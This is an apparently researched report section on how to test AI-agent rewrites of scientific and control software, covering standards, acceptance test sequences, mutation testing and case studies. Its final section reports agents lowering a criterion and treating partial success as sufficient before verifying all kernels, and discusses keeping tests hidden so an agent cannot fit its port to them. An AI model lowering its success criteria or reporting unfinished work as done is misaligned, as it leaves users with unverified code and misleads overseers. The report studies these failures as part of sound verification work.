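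The main reason to think that existing standards are enough is that if a program meets its requirements, passes its tests and has full coverage, it should not matter whether a person or an agent wrote it. Holloway and Graydon recount that the committee that wrote DO-178C had instructions to base it on objectives that were independent of technology. People also make translation errors, and the rules on unqualified tools already cover code that nobody has reason to trust.

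The opposing argument is that the standards also rely on how people develop software. No practical set of tests can cover every input, so DO-178C adds reviews, plans and records to make mistakes less likely. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must do much of the verification. This rule works best when the author and the reviewer are unlikely to make the same mistake, but two copies of one language model may well misread the same line, much as Kimi K3 repeated its own misreading in its tests.

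It is also difficult for people to review code as fast as an agent writes it. A supplier could leave the systematic review to other copies of the agent, as in the Bun port, and produce complete review records without any person understanding the code.

DO-178C mostly leaves out the reasons for its objectives, so it is hard to tell which of them depend on a human author. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument that connects the standard's evidence to safety, and they found the links difficult to discern. The case for the existing standards is strongest for requirements-based tests, whose results do not depend on who wrote the code, and weakest for reviews and independence. A supplier could address both weaknesses by having people review the port and by taking the expected results from the requirements or the original program, but this would use up some of the time the agent saved.

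## Which acceptance tests should an AI rewrite pass before it is used?

No single test would have found all the faults in the AI ports of 2026, so a rewrite needs several, each with a pass criterion fixed beforehand. Cheap and specific tests should come first, because a wrong number from one kernel is much easier to explain than a slightly wrong climate. For a chaotic scientific model, a sensible order is:

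1. Freeze the reference code, its build and its configuration.
2. Check the constants and every operation whose meaning may differ between the languages.
3. Replay each kernel on saved real states and log which branches it takes.
4. Run the assembled program briefly and check its energy and mass budgets.
5. Run it at the production time step and for the production length.
6. Compare ensembles of the old and new programs.
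7. Run both programs side by side before switching.

### Testing the parts

Freezing the reference means storing its outputs together with the source, compiler options, mathematical library, settings files, input data and number of processes. This does not detect faults in the port, but without it nobody can tell what caused a later difference. Coleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection*, ran into this problem with GAMESS. They added a small repair to both the original and the AI-modernised code, then compared the two in 40 paired runs. Fifteen pairs differed because the two copies contained different versions of the test software. After the team corrected that, 17 pairs differed because one program had been compiled at a lower optimisation level. With matching options, all 40 pairs agreed.

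Freezing takes a few extra builds and some storage. The team should also run the reference in a second environment, which can expose outputs that depend on uninitialised memory. Then the team should list the options the port supports. The NICAM port rejects any option the agent did not translate, so a user who selects one gets an error instead of a plausible wrong result.

The team can check operations and constants without running a simulation. A script can list every rounding function, integer division, power and sign function in the original, and the team can test each translation on exact halves, negative numbers, positive and negative zero, and NaN. Both programs should print their constants after reading their settings files, and a script can compare the lists. These tests run in seconds, but they miss omitted lines and correct operations applied to the wrong variable.

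Kernel replay catches most of the remaining mistakes inside a routine, but it takes far more work. In the CReSS project, extracting the kernels and their data took more than half of the development time. Each run to save data lasted about an hour, and one time step of one process produced more than 400 GB. The agent had to insert more than 2,000 commands to save data. Hoshino and colleagues point out that a 99% success rate would still leave about 20 of them missing or wrong.

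The test data included only each kernel's last call, so the test did not catch a missing branch. Saving every call is impractical, but recording which branches run takes little storage. One yes-or-no value for each of the 103 million grid cells takes 13 MB, and a count of how often a branch ran takes a few bytes. A team could collect the counts during a full reference run and then save a set of calls that together cover every branch.

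The log also helps explain failures. If the two versions take different branches in only one cell, and the tested value there is within a few ulps of the threshold, rounding is the likely cause. If they differ in thousands of cells, the agent has more likely mistranslated the condition.

### Testing the assembled program

A short run of the whole program can reveal steps missing between the kernels, especially if the team checks its budgets. For water, the budget error over any period is

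R = W(end) − W(start) − (water in − water out),

where W is the total amount in the model. R should be as close to zero in the port as in the original. In NICAM, a discrepancy in the energy budget led the team to the missing surface temperature. Such runs cost little. At the speed that Ren and colleagues measured, 60 time steps take about 24 seconds on one GPU.

The team has to compare fields as well as totals, because a budget can balance even when the physics is wrong. When the FESOM2 agent put all the sunlight into one layer of water, the ocean still received the right amount of heat, but at the wrong depth. The team should also repeat the run with several different process counts and check for outdated halo values. If a test fails, switches that turn off one part of the model at a time can help locate the fault. Koldunov and colleagues usually needed only three or four short runs to find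 the faulty part.

A long run at the production time step reveals instabilities and drifts that a short run cannot. Koldunov and colleagues recommend one to two simulated years. Simulating two years takes the Fortran version about half an hour on FESOM2's coarsest mesh and would take the GPU port one to two days on the finest. Two years is still too short to reveal a leak that appears only over decades, so a model intended for 60-year simulations needs at least one 60-year test run.

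Ensembles can detect small systematic changes that don't show up in a single run. They miss errors in code that the runs never execute, and they need a lot of computing time. At NICAM's measured speeds, the two sets of 100 ten-day runs would take roughly 850 GPU-hours. A failure can also take a long time to explain. Milroy and colleagues recall that diagnosing one in CESM took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition.

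Finally, the old and new programs should do the same real work for a while, with the old results remaining official. A weather service could start both from the same observations every day, compare the first few hours of the forecasts directly, and compare forecast accuracy over a season. This exposes problems with unusual inputs, restart files and different times of year, though rare events may not occur during the trial. Running both programs doubles the computing needed, so the team should fix the length of the trial in advance.

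### Five documented faults

In the table, "found" and "missed" describe what happened in the projects. The other entries are expectations.

| Fault | Operations and constants | Kernel replay | Short run | Production run | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stabilising constant (FESOM2) | Likely to find it | Likely to find it | Missed | Found | Possible |
| Wrong rounding rule (Quantum ESPRESSO) | Likely, if tested on exact halves | Only if the saved data contain a half | Only if a half occurs | Only if a half occurs | Only if halves are common |
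| Missing initialisation (NICAM) | No | Missed | Found | Likely to find it | Likely to find it |
| Stale halo (FESOM2) | No | Not on one process | Missed at a short time step | Found | Possible |
| Threshold flip (CReSS) | No | Found | Passed | Should pass | Should pass |

The threshold flip was a harmless rounding difference, so ideally kernel replay flags it, a person accepts it, and the later tests pass. An ensemble might have caught FESOM2's wrong constant early, because CESM's nine-step test reliably detected a changed time-stepping method. Side-by-side running is not in the table because its result depends on which jobs users run.

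Two of these faults produced no visible symptom until the production run. Simple tests that compare the constants and check the halos could have found both much earlier. A team that relies only on long runs will find such errors late and then have to search the whole program for them.

### A stricter sequence for a controller

A program that controls a brake or a valve is not chaotic, so it needs no ensembles. It should pass these tests, in addition to the reviews and coverage that safety standards require:

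1. Freeze the original program and the target processor. Take the largest acceptable error of each output, and the longest time allowed for each cycle, from the requirements.
2. Compare small kernels on every possible input. Two 16-bit inputs have 4.3 billion combinations, which take 72 minutes at a million tests per second. Three would take almost nine years, so larger kernels need a proof.
3. Test each threshold at its exact value and at the nearest representable numbers on either side. Where rounding can change the branch, both resulting commands must be acceptable.
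4. Replay recorded sensor readings through both complete programs and compare every command in every cycle.
5. Connect each program to a simulation of the machine, so that its commands affect the readings it receives next.
6. Give both programs the same faults, such as a lost sensor or a corrupted number.
7. Run the new program on the real hardware for longer than anyone may operate it without a restart, and past the limit of every timer.
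8. Let the new program calculate commands from live readings while the old one stays in control.

A single unexplained difference should fail the program. In the last test, the machine never responds to the new program's commands, so the simulation in the fifth test has to cover how it would respond. For the proofs, Altuntas and colleagues list tools that check whether two numerical programs are equivalent, in exact or floating-point arithmetic, and others that analyse when rounding can change which branch a program takes.

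Coleman and colleagues show how the sixth test can work, although the program they tested, GAMESS, is not a controller. They altered numbers in the part of the program that the old and modernised versions share, so both received the same fault. In 200 pairs of runs, the two versions always took the same number of steps and gave the same final energy. In 40 of those pairs, the energy was wrong and neither version reported an error. On these measures, the modernised code matched the original and was no safer.

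### Planting faults to measure the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by planting small faults in a program, one at a time, and counting how many the tests detect. In *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, Wu and Mitchell plant faults that include deleted statements, reversed conditions, and altered constants and operators. A fault in code that the tests never reach counts as missed, but a change that cannot affect any result should be left out of the count.

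Hook and Kelly (2009), in *Mutation Sensitivity Testing*, found that a few well-designed tests can detect many faults in scientific code, and that tightening the tolerance often helps more than adding tests. But a tighter tolerance also rejects more correct programs, as *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) shows.

A much larger experiment tested how well the KernelBench benchmark checks AI-written GPU routines. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted 10,303 faults in correct routines and kept the 7,384 that they could expose with at least one valid input. KernelBench's official check, which uses five random inputs and absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01, missed 16.9% of these faults. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults and 78.6% of precision faults, such as storing a result in 16 bits. In one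 problem, the correct outputs averaged 0.0000025, so a routine that returned only zeros passed.

Choosing inputs carefully worked better than using more of them. Two chosen inputs per problem detected 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% when Du and colleagues counted only faults they had not used to choose the inputs. However, extreme inputs can make a test reject correct routines. When the team reconstructed another published testing method, its largest inputs magnified ordinary rounding so much that this happened 107 times.

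A detection rate needs an error range, like any other measurement. For Shi's tool, with its 116 of 124 planted faults, the rate is p = 0.935. With n faults and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% range of

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

or 88% to 97%. For the best fixed tolerance, with 83 faults, the range is 58% to 75%. To show with 95% confidence that a test suite catches at least 99% of faults, a team would have to plant about 300 and miss none.

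The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If tests with a 93.5% detection rate have found 30 faults in a port, the port probably had about 32 originally, so about two remain. Across the range of 88% to 97%, the estimate falls from four remaining faults to one. This assumes that real faults are as easy to detect as planted ones, which is probably optimistic because the agent has already removed the obvious real faults.

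The planted faults should therefore resemble mistakes agents have made. A team could replace 0.1 with 10^−9, change how halves are rounded, restore a default that the settings file overrides, shorten a loop so that it skips the halo, or remove an initialisation step. Even a high detection rate cannot show that a port is correct, because it covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

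### When the old program has no tests

Many old programs have no tests. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026), by the AI company Mistral, describes one such program, a European energy company's simulator of underground reservoirs. Mistral has moved 40,000 of the simulator's 300,000 lines from Fortran 77 to C++. The account is promotional and does not give a tolerance, the number of test cases or the number of errors, so it is more useful as a description of a method than as evidence of accuracy.

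Before translating, Mistral built a system that saves the state of the Fortran program and loads it into the C++ version. The client's engineers chose intermediate quantities that had to match, in addition to the final results. Agents then translated one module at a time, while an engineer reviewed each design and a person reviewed each change. Mistral had first let agents work alone for a week, which produced working code that still looked like Fortran. In a second attempt, a team of planning, coding, testing and reviewing agents wrote better code but stalled on difficult bugs.

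The old program can supply the expected results, but someone still has to choose the inputs. In Mistral's simplified example, the Fortran loop calculates the gas density in every cell from the same row of a table, whereas the C++ version looks up the row for each cell's pressure. The results agree only if that same row is the right one for every cell. Mistral describes checking the C++ module against one saved density, 42.71834, which could easily match despite this difference. The real code may handle the table correctly, but a team should still test with inputs from many past jobs, ask experts for extreme cases, and use branch counts and planted faults to find what those tests miss.

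If the old program no longer runs, the team has to get its expected results elsewhere. Wu and Mitchell describe manufactured solutions, in which the tester chooses an answer and works backwards to a problem that has it. To test a program that calculates integrals, for example, the tester can choose any smooth function f and have the program integrate its derivative from a to b. The answer must be f(b) − f(a). The tester can also halve the step size, which should reduce the error by a factor of about 16 if the method is fourth-order.

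A metamorphic test compares two runs whose results should have a known relationship. If a model planet has the same surface everywhere, moving the starting weather one grid cell east should move the forecast one cell east. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) reports that such tests have been used in bioinformatics, image processing and programs that solve differential equations. These tests can show that a program solves its equations properly, but not that it matches the program it replaces.

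### Costs, old bugs and better models

Acceptance testing could use up the time that the agent saves, though computing appears to have been the smaller part of this problem in the NICAM port. At list prices, the AI use for the port and its analysis would have cost about $5,589. People sent the agent 797 instructions, 355 about the porting itself and 442 about review, verification and the ensembles. The two main limits on progress were human review and the usage limits of the team's subscription.

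People should therefore spend their time setting the criteria, investigating failures and reviewing the riskiest code, and leave routine comparisons to scripts. A team that cannot run every test can approve the port for fewer uses. If it has run only ten-day tests, for example, it might use the port for short forecasts and keep the Fortran for climate simulations.

It is safer to port the program faithfully, including its bugs, and repair them in both versions after the port is accepted. If the agent repairs bugs while translating, any difference from the original could be either a repair or a translation error. Coleman and colleagues ported first and repaired later with a fault that could make parallel runs of GAMESS hang forever. A one-line repair reduced the number of hangs from eight in ten affected runs to none, and the repaired old and new versions then agreed in all 40 comparisons.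 If a bug reads uninitialised memory, however, the team has to repair the reference first, because the bug has no fixed result to copy.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but current models still fail often enough that their code needs testing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* tested 15 models on 17 finite-element tasks, and the best wrote a correct program in 87.1% of single attempts. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three.

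Newer models should improve on this, but small error rates add up over a large port. If a model has a 99.9% chance of translating each of 1,000 routines correctly, and the errors are independent, the whole port has only a 37% chance of being correct. Better models will make testing less work, because people will have fewer failures to investigate, but teams will still need to test what a model writes to learn whether it is good enough.

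### What to fix before the agent starts

Agents can lose track of a criterion or lower it. Hoshino and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 extract 15 CReSS kernels and check them against saved data. They interrupted each run after 30 minutes of work, and a new session continued from a progress report the agent had written. In five runs, the agent received the full instructions only at the start, while in five others the instructions also remained available as files.

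All five runs with the files finished the task, compared with three of the five without them. These counts alone are weak evidence that the files helped, because a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 22% of the time if they made no difference. The two failures are more informative. In one, the agent forgot a rule for recovering from errors, blamed the wrong routine and kept trying to repair it. In the other, it treated partial success as sufficient and tried to move on before verifying all 15 kernels.

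Even with the files, one run wastefully repeated the resource-intensive data-saving step seven times. Hoshino and colleagues then added a rule requiring the agent to look for similar mistakes before trying again. The four valid runs with that rule needed one to three attempts each.

An agent's own tests are a weak safeguard too. The finite-element study examined 249 runs in which the agent submitted a wrong program. The tests shared an error with the program in 28.5% of these runs and did not cover enough cases in 73.1%. In an exploratory trial, giving the testing to a separate agent raised the chance of three successes in three attempts to 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for agents that worked alone. In a port, the original code can supply the expected results instead.

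Coleman and colleagues divided the work sensibly when they repaired GAMESS. The developers fixed the criteria, the agent proposed the change, and the test runs decided whether to accept it. For a port, the people who use the results should choose the important quantities and the largest harmless differences. Someone who understands the arithmetic should derive the tolerances for single kernels from rounding errors or from the reference code's own variation. Before translation begins, they should store the following where the agent can read what it needs but change nothing:

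- the reference build and its outputs
- the tolerances and margins, with the reason for each
- the configurations, time steps and run lengths to test
- the script that decides whether the port passes

Some test inputs and all the planted faults should stay hidden from the agent, so that it cannot fit the port to them. It can still write more tests, run the comparisons and suggest why a comparison failed. If a tolerance turns out to be wrong, someone not working on the translation should change it, record the reason and repeat every test that used it.
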